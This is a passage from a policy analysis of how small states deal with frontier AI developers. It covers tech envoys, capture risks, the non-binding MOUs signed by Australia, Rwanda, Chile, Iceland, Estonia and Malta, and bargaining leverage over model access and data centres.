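DiploFoundation's 2023 survey found that 63 countries had some presence in Silicon Valley. Far fewer had a diplomat who focused on technology. Buckup and Canazza's *What is tech diplomacy and why does it matter?* counted around 20 formal or acting tech envoys among more than 70 consulates in the San Francisco area in 2023. Most countries have assigned the work to an existing consulate or ministry.

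| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech ambassador with an office near the companies | Denmark | Regular contact with headquarters, and one address for companies to write to | Several staff abroad |
| Technology as a priority of an existing consulate | Austria | The building and the consul are already there | The consul has other duties |
| Science office | Switzerland | Good contacts among researchers | No political mandate |
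| Envoy or unit in the foreign ministry at home | Brazil (a larger state) | Close to ministers and other departments | Fewer informal contacts with company staff |
| Special envoy for AI | The Netherlands (a larger state) | One person who follows one technology | May deal mostly with other governments |
| Digital ministry in the lead | Singapore | Negotiators know the systems the state would use | The same ministry also promotes and regulates the industry |
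| Head of government in the lead | Any state, for a few large requests | The best chance of seeing the head of a company | Little time to follow up |

Switzerland's science office, Swissnex, is part of the state secretariat for education and research and handles academic and scientific exchange. Such exchange may be more useful with frontier AI developers than it was with Facebook, because many of the people who understand a new model's dangers are researchers, who are more likely to discuss their work with another scientist than with a consul. But a science attaché cannot make commitments for the government.

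Brazil has based its tech envoy both abroad and at home. *Why more lower-income nations are engaging in tech diplomacy* (Cheney, 2022) describes the envoy, Eugenio Garcia, as posted to Silicon Valley. By the time of *Technology for Whom and for What?* (Garcia, 2025), the envoy was working from the foreign ministry in Brasília. Brazil has over 200 million people and can expect companies to come to it. A small state that keeps its envoy at home has to assume they won't and budget for travel.

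The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, appointed Harry Verweij as its first special envoy for AI in 2026. In an interview published by the Government of the Netherlands, Verweij describes the job as putting the country's international AI strategy into practice, reducing strategic dependencies and strengthening cooperation. Verweij notes that countries are already making strategic decisions about access to the most advanced models. Yet the partners Verweij describes are almost all governments, and Verweij would count it a success if they came to see the Netherlands as constructive and reliable. Such an envoy may be well placed to deal with Washington, but someone else still needs to have contacts at the developers.

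If a digital ministry leads, its officials can judge whether a company's offer is any good, but they also tend to want the product and may later have to enforce rules against the company. A prime minister can get meetings that an ambassador cannot, but doesn't have time to find out every month what has changed. Any state that relies on its head of government therefore needs officials who maintain contact between meetings.

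#### Is a Silicon Valley office worth it?

At a 2024 book launch reported in Digital Watch's *Tech Diplomacy* (2024), Kurbalija said that a post in Silicon Valley might be neither necessary nor proportionate for most small states, and that they would do better to choose a few priorities and use AI to make up for their lack of staff. Ittelson added that many smaller countries already do this work from their capitals. DiploFoundation builds AI tools for diplomatic reporting, so it has an interest in the advice to use AI, but the point about proportion does not depend on that advice. A team of five diplomats is small for Denmark but would be a large share of the foreign service of a country with half a million people.

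Denmark has moved partly in this direction. In about 2023 it brought the ambassador home to Copenhagen and left the team in California. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* gives as reasons that much of the work now lay in Brussels and other capitals, and that relations with the American companies had matured enough for the team to handle daily business. The ambassador still visits regularly. This suggests that the most senior person need not live near the companies, although Denmark made the change only after about six years with an ambassador there.

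The case for having a presence in San Francisco is stronger for AI than Kurbalija allows, at least for a state that wants early information, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. But one well-chosen person may be enough.

There are cheaper ways to have someone near the companies. The European Commission's office in San Francisco rents space in the Irish consulate and shares the costs. Its staff spend much of their time in Sacramento, talking to California legislators who are writing technology laws. A small state's envoy could do the same, since these laws bind the developers. Pakistan, a far larger country, had no tech diplomat in Silicon Valley in 2022 but prioritized contact with Pakistanis who worked there. Small states have fewer nationals in the industry, but they can find out who they are at almost no cost.

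### The companies' diplomats

Large technology companies have employed people for this work for years. By 2019 Google had a senior vice-president for global affairs, Kent Walker, who toured foreign capitals with proposals for regulation. Kurbalija suggests inferring such representatives' aims from how their company makes money. Google and Meta keep large teams in Brussels, where the EU makes rules that affect their business, while Huawei is active in the standards bodies in Geneva and Microsoft in negotiations on cyber security. A small state that works out these aims first will know which of its requests affect the company's interests, and may find that the right person to talk to is in Brussels or Singapore rather than California.

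The frontier developers have started to build similar staffs. At OpenAI, George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments infrastructure and AI services. This gives a small state an obvious person to contact, and he has a reason to say yes because the programme exists to make agreements with governments. For the same reason, the programme is a poor source of information about the drawbacks of what it offers.

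On 4 August 2026, Anthropic appointed its first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who had led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Cuéllar reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which puts him close to the company's decision-makers. But his job also includes relations with the US government, and Anthropic appointed him during disputes with Washington over a Pentagon blacklist and export controls. A small country's foreign minister will have to compete for his time with these disputes, the company's most urgent problem.

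Both companies hired people who know from the inside how governments reach decisions. Few small states have an envoy who has worked inside a frontier developer, so the companies' diplomats are likely to understand governments better than those states' envoys understand the companies. Denmark's plan to recruit technical experts from outside the foreign service is one attempt to narrow this gap.

AI companies now deal directly with governments at the highest level. In June 2026 the heads of AI companies met the leaders of the G7, seven large, rich democracies, at the summit in Évian, France. No G7 member is a small state. The EU takes part in the group's meetings, which gives Denmark and Estonia some indirect representation, but Singapore attends only when the host invites it. Such summits may slightly weaken a small state's position, because a company head who can settle matters with seven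 large governments in two or three days has less reason to travel to the capitals of small ones.

### Capture and its remedies

Capture occurs when officials who deal with a company on the public's behalf come to serve the company's interests, often without noticing. It is an old problem in regulation, and diplomacy with companies is especially prone to it because an envoy's success depends on being welcome at the company.

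Klynge, Denmark's first tech ambassador, left the post early in 2020 (ScandAsia 2020) and joined Microsoft as vice-president for European government affairs. In 2018, Klynge had publicly praised Microsoft's president as accessible when other companies were refusing access. There is no sign that Klynge favoured Microsoft while in office, and the praise may simply have been accurate. But Microsoft gained someone who knew how Danish ministers thought about its competitors, and Denmark had no permanent tech ambassador until August. Such a departure hurts a small state more than a large one, because only one or two people may hold its contacts with the companies.

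Secrecy makes these conflicts hard to spot. Diplomats report home in confidence, and technology companies are, as Eggeling observes, "often even more secretive and closed" than diplomatic institutions. As a result, a parliament may learn that a meeting took place but never find out what the company asked for.

Envoys also depend on the companies for much of what they know. Klynge said in 2019 that a government can hardly regulate a technology without some insight into it, and wanted companies to be more transparent. The problem is worse in AI because almost everything known about a model before its release comes from its developer, and as Verweij points out, even the developers cannot fully explain some of their systems' behaviour. An envoy may believe a company's briefing and pass it on, and the minister at home may mistake it for independent advice.

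Independent groups do not always solve this. DataEthics.eu's *Six ways Big Tech manifests its soft power* claims that technology companies finance organisations in Denmark with names that sound like non-profits, and that officials are less wary of them as a result. It gives the example of a media publishers' group whose director is a consultant paid by Google. It also mentions Access Now, a digital rights organisation that takes money from both technology companies and the Danish foreign ministry, but does not regard it as a front. Company money doesn't make an organisation's advice wrong, but an envoy should know about it before using the advice as a second opinion.

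Several remedies are available, and most are cheap:

- **Published agreements.** If a government publishes what it has signed with a developer, parliament can see what the state has promised, and other small states can compare terms. Prices and details of security weaknesses may have to stay secret. The existence of the agreement, its length and the state's own obligations rarely do.
- **Cooling-off periods.** These bar officials from taking certain jobs for a time after they leave. The European Commission, for example, forbids former commissioners to lobby it on their old subjects for two years. A complete ban on working in the industry would be a mistake for a small state, which needs people with experience of both sides and would struggle to recruit them. A ban on lobbying one's former colleagues covers the most serious risk.
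- **Reports to parliament.** Denmark's public indicators are a start, but the ministry chose them itself and they mostly record activity. A more useful annual report would list the companies that officials met, what the government asked for and what it got. It should also list what the companies asked for.
- **Independent expertise.** Denmark's AI specialist and its planned cooperation with universities and think tanks give ministers someone to ask who does not work for a developer. This helps only if these people see the company's claims early enough to question them.

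It also helps to keep the envoy separate from officials seeking investment from the same company. DIIS criticised Denmark for mixing political criticism of the technology companies with promotion of Danish business. Klynge said commerce took up little of the job, but the 2024 strategy again includes exports and foreign investment among the ministry's tasks. In a very small government, the same three or four people may have to do all of this work. As a practical safeguard, someone outside the group, such as an auditor or a parliamentary committee, can read the agreements before anyone signs them.

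## What do the agreements give a small state, and do they bind?

Most agreements between governments and frontier developers are memorandums of understanding (MOUs), statements of shared intentions that normally create no legal duties. A minister can usually sign one without a tender or a vote in parliament. The public often sees only a press release from each side, so it is hard to tell what either has promised. Australia, a much larger state, has published its full MOU with Anthropic, which is a good guide to what such documents contain.

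### The Australian text, clause by clause

Tim Ayres, Australia's industry minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the MOU on 1 April 2026, and the Australian Government (2026) published it under the same date. Apart from some opening statements of goodwill, it has these clauses:

| Clause | Subject | Wording | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Australian law | Anthropic "is committed to upholding Australia's laws and values" | The laws apply to the company in Australia anyway |
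| 2.1 | Safety | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute | An intention, with no date and no named model |
| 2.2 | Offices and research | Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and work with universities | An intention; a few meetings would satisfy it |
| 3.1 | Economic effects | Use of the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models, to study farming, mining, health care and finance | An intention, though it names a real source of data |
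| 3.2 | Energy | Anthropic "recognises" that Australia needs more electricity and "welcomes" talks about it | An opinion |
| 3.3 | Data centres | Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations | An act that outsiders can check |
| 4.1 | Supply chains | Forecasting what infrastructure AI will need in the region | An intention; nobody has the task of writing the forecast |
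| 5.1 | Start-ups and training | Support that "could include" work with two public bodies | An intention |
| 5.2 | Local benefits | Anthropic "intends to take steps" to share access to its infrastructure, and "will promote and support skills development" | First an intention, then an act of no stated size |
| 5.3 | Public service | "Explore opportunities" to help with the public service's AI plan | An intention |

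Clause 3.3 is the firmest because the government has set out what it expects of companies that build data centres, and anyone can compare Anthropic's conduct with those expectations. But a company that wants permits and grid connections in Australia would have good reason to follow them even without an MOU. Clause 5.2 also contains a promise to act, on workers' skills, but one online course would fulfil it.

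Clause 2.1 would matter most to a state that wants early knowledge of dangerous models, but it has no main verb. It does not commit Anthropic to giving the AI Safety Institute a model, a test result or an incident report by any particular date.

According to its final part, the MOU is "a statement of intent and is not intended to have legal effect". It gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulation. Australia can have similar dealings with other companies, and neither party has to agree to anything further.

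Small states would benefit from copying the sentence about preferential treatment. After a minister has been photographed with a company's chief executive, officials choosing a supplier may assume that the minister has already chosen that company. With this sentence in the agreement, they can safely choose another.

The Australian text has no end date, budget, named contact or schedule of meetings. Adding them would not have made it binding, but a fixed annual meeting would help a small state with two or three people working on the subject. Without one, the state depends on the company's staff finding time for it.

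### Why an agreement with a company is not a treaty

A state and a company cannot make a treaty, so stronger wording could not have turned the Australian MOU into one. Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as an agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". The document's title makes no difference. In 1994 the International Court of Justice found that Qatar and Bahrain had bound themselves by signing the minutes of a meeting.

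The best-known case on this point, *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.*, concerned a concession Iran granted to a British oil company in 1933. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for treaties it made after a certain date, so Britain had to show that the concession was one of them. Britain argued that the concession had also settled a dispute between the two governments, with help from the League of Nations. In 1952 the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction because the concession was "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation", and Britain was not a party to it.

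That rule helped the weaker state, because Iran did not have to answer to Britain in court for a contract with a British company. But it works against a small state that relies on a developer's promises. The United States owes Malta nothing under an agreement that OpenAI signed, and Malta cannot take OpenAI to the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to cases there.

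Treaties and contracts also differ in the excuses they allow. Under Article 27 of the same Vienna Convention, a state may not use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. But a company can often use its home country's law to justify not delivering, and its lawyers will normally make sure the contract allows this.

A company's promises can still bind it if they are in a contract. The parties can agree to take disputes to private arbitrators, whose decisions courts in most countries will enforce under a 1958 convention. In 1977, for example, an arbitrator ordered Libya to honor the oil concessions it had taken from two American companies, and held that international law could govern the concessions without making them treaties.

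### What a contract adds

A ministry that depends on a model needs answers to several practical questions, none of which the Australian MOU deals with:

| Question | What a good contract would contain |
|---|---|
| What will it cost? | A price, and a limit on increases, for a set number of years |
| Will it work? | A minimum share of the time that the service must be running, and a refund if it falls short |
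| What if the company retires the model? | Notice, perhaps a year, and help with moving to a new version |
| Who can use the data? | Rules on storage and access, a ban on training with the data, and deletion at the end |
| Who decides disputes? | A named court or arbitration body, and the law it must apply |
| What if the home government forbids delivery? | The company may stop without paying damages, but has to give notice, refund fees paid in advance, return the data and apply for a licence if one is available |

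Negotiators for a small state will get the least on the last question. No contract with a customer could have made Anthropic disobey the US order of June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access. A customer can only negotiate what the company owes it after such an order.

Damages are often small too. Software suppliers usually limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid over the past year. If the service is free, that limit may be close to zero. A hospital that builds its appointment system on donated credits has little to claim if the credits run out.

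Contracts also bind the state. It may owe minimum payments for years after a better or cheaper model has come out, and in a commercial dispute it usually cannot claim immunity from foreign courts. So it makes little sense to put everything in a contract. Regular talks and research visits can stay in an MOU, since nobody could specify them precisely. Anything a hospital or tax office needs every day should be in a contract. The Australian MOU allows for such contracts, because the parties "may establish separate arrangements" on particular subjects.

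### OpenAI's programme for governments

OpenAI makes many of its government agreements through OpenAI for Countries, the programme that George Osborne runs. Some of its large projects abroad are data centres, such as the one in Abu Dhabi, but its agreements with small states are mostly about getting people to use its products.

Osborne made the case for this in OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). "Capability overhang" is his term for the gap between people who take full advantage of AI and everyone else. The company found that its typical power user uses about seven times as much of the models' advanced reasoning as its typical user. Among more than 70 countries with high ChatGPT use, some use three times as much per person as others, and income differences do not fully explain this. He warns that countries with low use may fall behind in ways that are hard to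 reverse.

These figures measure use of OpenAI's own product. A country would appear to be behind if its people preferred Gemini or Claude, or if they had tried ChatGPT for difficult work and found it unhelpful. A government that wants its citizens to use AI more should choose its own measure of success.

OpenAI (2026) says it fits each agreement to local priorities, such as education, worker training, public services or support for start-ups. That gives a small state some room to shape the offer if it prepares its own list of priorities. Otherwise, it will probably get what the company gave the previous country.

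### Rwanda and Chile

Rwanda and Chile each have more than ten million people, so they are included here as comparisons rather than as small states. They are useful comparisons because neither has much market power and both have signed the kind of agreement a small state can expect.

Rwanda signed a three-year MOU with Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic says it will support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and deaths in childbirth. Government software developers get Claude, Claude Code, training and API credits. The MOU also formalises an education agreement from the previous autumn, with 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators and AI training for public servants.

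The Rwandan Ministry of ICT and Innovation's account, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, covers the same three areas but mentions neither the number of licences nor the credits, so Rwandans can learn more about the deal from the company than from their ministry. Neither side gives the value of the credits or explains what happens to the developers' projects when the credits run out.

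Some of the benefits have a time limit. In its announcement of the education agreement, Anthropic (2025) said that the government would train up to 2,000 teachers and some civil servants, and that those who finished would get a year of access to Claude tools. It also reported that nine out of ten users liked Chidi, a learning companion built on Claude. But that result covered only the first two weeks and came from a training company's students across Africa, so it doesn't show how Chidi performs in Rwandan schools. Neither side's account of the MOU includes any results in health or education.

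Chile's agreement is newer and commits the parties to less. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed an MOU with OpenAI at a conference in California on 17 November. The two sides will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork, training civil servants, and advising and mentoring start-ups. OpenAI said the MOU "sets no investment or purchasing commitment", and the parties have yet to agree on what each will provide. A US government programme that promotes exports of American AI backs the deal.

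For now, Chile has a joint team to write a work plan. That is a reasonable first step, and Chile can still look at other suppliers because it has not committed to buying anything. An MOU can bring more. Singapore's MOU with OpenAI comes with a stated commitment of more than S$300 million from the company, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

### Iceland's teacher pilot

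In 2025 Anthropic announced a project in Iceland, a country of about 400,000 people, that it called one of the world's first national AI education pilots. The European teachers' unions thought the announcement misleading. According to ETUCE's *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education*, the project was a six-month experiment with about 7 percent of the country's primary and secondary teachers. About 260 teachers in upper secondary and vocational schools got Claude, and about 300 teachers of younger pupils got Google's Gemini. Taking part was voluntary, and participants only had to fill in a short survey every few weeks.

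The exaggeration persisted after April 2026, when the pilot was due to end. In May, The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) described the project as giving all teachers in Iceland access to Claude. A government can guard against this by asking to approve the company's announcement before it goes out.

The pilot was sensibly designed for a small state. It was short, it used two suppliers, and the teachers' union helped plan it. The Directorate of Education and School Services said it would evaluate the effects before deciding whether schools should use such tools. But its public page, *AI Pilot Project*, has sections on the project's purpose, technology, data protection and the Icelandic language, and none on results. Until the directorate publishes results, other countries that copy the design can't learn from the outcome.

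### AI Leap in Estonia's schools

Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, has published far more about its programme, AI Leap. According to Eurydice, a European network for information on education, the president's digital advisers, the education ministry and local technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and Wise, started the programme. OpenAI committed to providing ChatGPT Edu, a version for education systems, along with API services and technical support.

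The main product is a learning app that OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built on ChatGPT. According to Apolitical, an online platform for public servants, ordinary ChatGPT writes an essay on Greek gods if a student asks for one, while the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as asking students to explain their reasoning, and the project keeps testing the app against them. Estonia also insisted that OpenAI not train its models on students' conversations, and that the app be able to recognise signs of distress and direct a student to Estonian support services.

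The first year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. The budget was €4 million, half from the ministry and half from private partners. That is about €160 per person, including training and research. Teachers got ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2025. Students had to wait until late January 2026, because schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until the law changed in December.

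Teachers took to the tools faster than students did:

- **Teachers.** By March 2026, 71 percent had activated their accounts, up from 59 percent in December. In late 2024, 47 percent of teachers in one study had never used AI in their work. In a survey of almost 800 AI Leap teachers in spring 2026, 95 percent had, as Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) reports. The two samples differ, but the change is too large for that to explain all of it.
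- **Students.** By March, about 7,700 had activated the app and just under half of those used it each week. That is fewer than one in five of the students who could have had it, after only two months.

The averages do not show the large differences between schools. Someone in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April, and found that people at some schools did not know how to create an account (Õpetajate Leht, *Tehisaru*, 2026).

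OpenAI reported on the first year in November. A Korean summary of its report, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), gives the main figures. The 723 teachers who made an estimate said AI saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week. These are their own guesses, and teachers who answer such a survey are probably keener on AI than the rest. The learning app did badly, with an average rating of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 people. Its net promoter score, the share who would warmly recommend it minus the share who would not, was −27.5.

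No one yet knows whether the app helps students learn. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests and students' chat logs. The university expected findings before the end of 2026. OpenAI's report contains no learning results, and the company acknowledges that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto. Estonia's trial only partly follows this advice, because OpenAI is a partner in it.

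In September, before the trial results were in, Estonia extended AI Leap to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach younger children, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Basic-school pupils do not have the app yet, and the programme there focuses on training teachers. Training teachers first is safer while the trial is unfinished, though some Estonians find it too hesitant.

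### Malta's free year of ChatGPT Plus

Under Malta's agreement with OpenAI, announced in May 2026, residents aged 14 and over and Maltese citizens abroad can take a free AI course of about two hours, designed by the University of Malta. Those who pass get a year of either ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI's standard paid subscription) or Microsoft 365 Personal.

News reports put a large value on the offer. Miami Herald's *Sam Altman's bold new ChatGPT deal puts Malta ahead of U.S. citizens* gives Malta's population as 574,250 and the list price as $240 a year. If every resident took ChatGPT Plus, the total would be:

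574,250 × $240 = $137.8 million

This is an upper limit for residents, because it includes children under 14, who cannot take the course, and people who would never want a subscription. It also doesn't show what Malta paid or what the service costs OpenAI. The parties have not disclosed the price, and The Next Web assumes a deep discount or a subsidy. OpenAI's cost depends on how much people use the service, so someone who passes the course and then doesn't use ChatGPT costs it almost nothing.

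Actual uptake has been much lower. In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people registered and 15,839 completed the course, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished. If all of them chose ChatGPT Plus, their subscriptions would have a list price of:

32,000 × $240 = $7.7 million

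That is less than 6 percent of the ceiling, and the real figure is lower because some people chose Microsoft. Weekly completions have also fallen, from more than 2,200 at the start to fewer than 1,000 since July.

32,000 people in half a year is still a good result for a voluntary course. About one resident in eighteen has now passed a basic test on what AI can and cannot do. But the government has reported only the number of certificates, not how many people still use their subscription or what they use it for.

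The public cannot judge whether the deal was good value because the government refuses to publish it. Silvio Schembri, the minister responsible, told parliament on 3 November that the agreement contained confidential and commercially sensitive information, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. He offered to show it in confidence to Darren Carabott, the opposition member who had asked for it. This would allow some scrutiny, but Carabott could not tell voters what the agreement said.

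### Skills, language and contacts

Access to a chatbot is a smaller gain than the announcements suggest, because most people who wanted one already had it. Before AI Leap, between 64 and 90 percent of Estonian students were using commercial AI tools for schoolwork. OpenAI's November report cites a survey of 5,000 teenagers in ten European countries, in which 79 percent had used AI for homework but only 47 percent had received any guidance on how to use it. OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* argues that teachers become more important as AI improves. Estonia's teacher training and Malta's course both address the lack of guidance, and may be more useful than the licences.

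A small state could also hope for models that work better in its language. Estonia's app answers only in Estonian, except in language lessons. That is useful, but it does not show that the underlying model has improved at Estonian. To find out, a state would need to run a set of test questions in its own language on every new version. This costs little and would give its officials specific results to take to the developer. Estonia already does something similar with its 19 criteria for tutoring.

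These projects also bring a state into contact with people at the company who work on the product. Denmark's tech ambassador struggled to get past the public-affairs staff. In Iceland, practising teachers led the Claude group and became what a union official called "an important link" between their colleagues and Anthropic. Such contacts are useful for getting a fault in a classroom tool fixed. They are much less likely to bring early warning of a dangerous model, since the company's education staff may not know about it.

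### Dependence, data and the end of the free year

AI Leap has published a summary of a risk assessment it commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. Several of the 12 risks in the summary come from relying on a foreign supplier. The supplier could raise its prices until the programme strains the state budget, or its service could fail and disrupt teaching. A model controlled by a foreign company could also convey values that conflict with Estonia's. But the centre counts a domestic replacement as a risk too, because it might be worse and less secure.

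How easily a state can leave depends on what it owns. Estonia could still use its tutoring criteria, trained teachers and research if it moved the app to another company's model. Its teachers also have both ChatGPT and Gemini, so many of them already know an alternative. Malta can keep its course, but the choice it offers between two products protects it less than it seems to, because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest backer.

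Dependence can also grow through habit. The Next Web points out that government deals bring OpenAI users who would not have bought a subscription themselves but may later pay for one. That is their choice, and if they find ChatGPT worth $20 a month, they have benefited from the free year. But the state has helped one company find customers, and it should get something in return.

Data protection depends partly on which product a state accepts. Estonia obtained a ban on training with students' conversations. Malta accepted ChatGPT Plus, a consumer product, and OpenAI has used consumers' conversations for training unless they switch this off. Malta may have negotiated better terms, but the agreement is secret, so users can't tell. EU data protection law covers users in both countries in any case. A state outside the EU has to rely more on its own law and the terms it negotiates.

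The first Maltese subscriptions will run out in about May 2027. Unless the government extends the offer, subscribers can then pay for ChatGPT themselves, go back to the free version or switch to a competitor. The government would negotiate an extension from a weak position if it waited until thousands of people were about to lose a service they had grown used to. This winter, it could ask a sample of the 32,000 how often they use ChatGPT and for what. If most of them rarely open it, Malta can let the offer lapse and spend the money on more courses. If many rely on it, the government can invite several companies to bid for the second year.

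## What can a small state offer or withhold?

If Malta and OpenAI negotiate a second year, each side's bargaining power will depend on how well it would do without the other. This fallback, which negotiators call an outside option, affects the price.

### Bargaining with an outside option

Suppose access to a model is worth V to a state. Without a deal, the state would use the best substitute it can get, which is worth D, so it will pay at most V − D for the model. Serving the state costs the developer C, and the developer will not accept less than that. If the developer has no other use for the capacity, a deal creates a joint gain of V − D − C. Splitting that gain equally gives the price:

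price = C + (V − D − C)/2 = (V − D + C)/2

With V = 100, D = 60 and C = 10, the state would pay up to 40, the developer would accept as little as 10, and they settle on 25. If a better substitute raises D to 80, the state will pay no more than 20, and the price falls to 15 even though the state never uses the substitute.

Singapore's government pointed to alternatives when it had no access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 5 May 2026, its digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) told parliament that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable cyber security abilities and was more widely available. The ministry also expected open-source models to catch up within months. A government without access has an obvious reason to say this, but a developer that believes it will expect to earn less from a deal.

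The formula assumes that both sides know all the values, negotiate only about price and are equally patient. A minister who needs an announcement before an election will probably get less than half of the gain. The formula also assumes that the developer's capacity would otherwise stand idle, which is often untrue. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes AI companies racing for computing power while public opinion turns against new data centres. If another customer would pay 30 for the same capacity, the developer's minimum price is 30 instead of 10:

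| Situation | Developer's minimum | State's maximum | Price | What the state ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity, D = 60 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 75 |
| Idle capacity, D = 80 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 85 |
| Rival customer offers 30, D = 60 | 30 | 40 | 35 | 65 |
| Rival customer offers 30, D = 80 | 30 | 20 | No deal | 80 |
| Rival customer offers 50, D = 60 | 50 | 40 | No deal | 60 |

The last column is V minus the price, or D if there is no deal. When capacity is scarce, a good substitute may no longer get the state a discount, but it still reduces the state's loss if the company turns it away.

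Developers also worry about precedents. Suppose ten states each pay 25, and one of them finds a better substitute and asks to pay 15. If the other nine find out and get the same price, the developer loses 90 from them to keep a customer that brings in a profit of 5, so it would rather lose the customer. This is a particular problem for a small state, because its business is worth so little compared with what the developer could lose from other customers. It may do better to ask for something other customers can't easily claim, such as engineers' time to improve a model in the national language. A secret discount would also avoid setting a precedent, which may be one reason developers like confidential agreements, but then parliament cannot check the terms.

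A state can also pay partly in kind. If it gives the developer something that is worth 20 to the developer and costs the state nothing, the price in the first example falls from 25 to 15. Most assets cost something to give, and the state then gains only if the developer values the asset at more than that cost. The asset must also be hard for the developer to get elsewhere.

### Energy, land and data centres

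Developers need electricity, land and building permits, and some small states can offer them. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models the effect of building data centres wherever energy, water, land and fibre connections are favourable, and sending the computing work there. This would cut construction costs by 44 to 47 percent and energy costs by 17 to 20 percent, compared with expanding energy systems to meet demand where it arises. A host can bargain for part of that saving, but it competes with every other country that has a good site.

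Speed may matter more than cheap power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime. On these figures, a company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to start a year earlier. A small state where one ministry and one grid operator can settle everything may therefore have more to offer than its energy prices suggest. It would lose this advantage if the project got stuck waiting for a grid connection.

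Singapore, which is short of land and energy, has gained more by rationing data centre capacity. It stopped construction of new data centres in 2019, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application*, and has since allowed only limited amounts. *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026), a fact sheet from the country's Economic Development Board, reports that more than 20 proposals competed for 200 megawatts in the latest round. The four winners promised research with local partners and will get at least half of their power from green sources.

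All four are data-centre operators, and the fact sheet mentions no promise of access to a frontier model. The capacity Singapore allocated is also small by the standards of frontier AI. In spring 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement with Amazon for up to five gigawatts, 25 times as much. A developer that finds Singapore's terms too demanding can serve its users there from another country.

Hosting data centres can take up a large share of a small state's electricity, as it does in Ireland. Data centres used 23 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. Their consumption rose by 10 percent in 2025, compared with 2 percent for all other customers. The Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* reports that the regulator now requires data centres seeking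 a grid connection to meet at least 80 percent of their annual demand from new renewable projects, which they have six years to develop, and to be able to supply electricity back to the market.

Competition between hosts makes such conditions harder to impose. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* finds that American states and towns bid against one another in secret, rush into deals for fear of missing out, and discuss benefits for residents only at the end of the talks. Small states bidding for the same project could easily do the same.

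### State investment funds

Singapore's two large state investors, GIC and Temasek, both own shares in Anthropic. GIC manages the country's foreign reserves. Temasek also owns part of OpenAI and, according to The Standard's *Temasek targets big jump in AI investments* (2026), wants to raise AI from 6 percent of its portfolio to as much as 15 percent within five years.

Both funds invested when Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, and GIC co-led the round (Anthropic 2026). The round valued the company at $965 billion, so each billion dollars bought only about 0.1 percent of it. A shareholder of that size can probably get a meeting with senior managers, which Denmark's first tech ambassador often could not, but it cannot tell them whom to serve.

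GIC went further on 10 August, when it joined Anthropic and the Australian investment manager Macquarie in setting up Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic long-term. GIC and funds that Macquarie manages will own the venture and provide most of the equity for each project, according to Macquarie (2026). Anthropic badly needs this investment in data centres. But the venture will focus at first on the United States, where Singapore's government has no authority over the sites, and the announcement mentions no model access for Singapore.

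Nothing so far shows that Singapore's investments have bought it access. The US order to cut off foreigners came two weeks after Anthropic announced the May round, and no exemption for Singapore was announced, despite its shareholdings. When Tiong asked in July how the government would secure access, MDDI answered that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape it. The ministry planned to use several providers and did not mention the funds.

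Using the funds as leverage would also contradict the government's account of them. *Aligning Senior Management Incentive Structures at Temasek Holdings and GIC* (Singapore Ministry of Finance, 2026) calls them commercial entities and says the government does not interfere in their operational decisions. If it started interfering, other countries might treat the funds' investments as political. The United States also has some leverage over the funds, because section 892 of its tax code exempts some of foreign governments' investment income from tax. *Exposure of Singapore's Reserves to Proposed Changes to Section 892* (Singapore Ministry of Finance, 2026) records that Tiong asked in February how the proposed changes could affect the funds.

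### Product testing and language data

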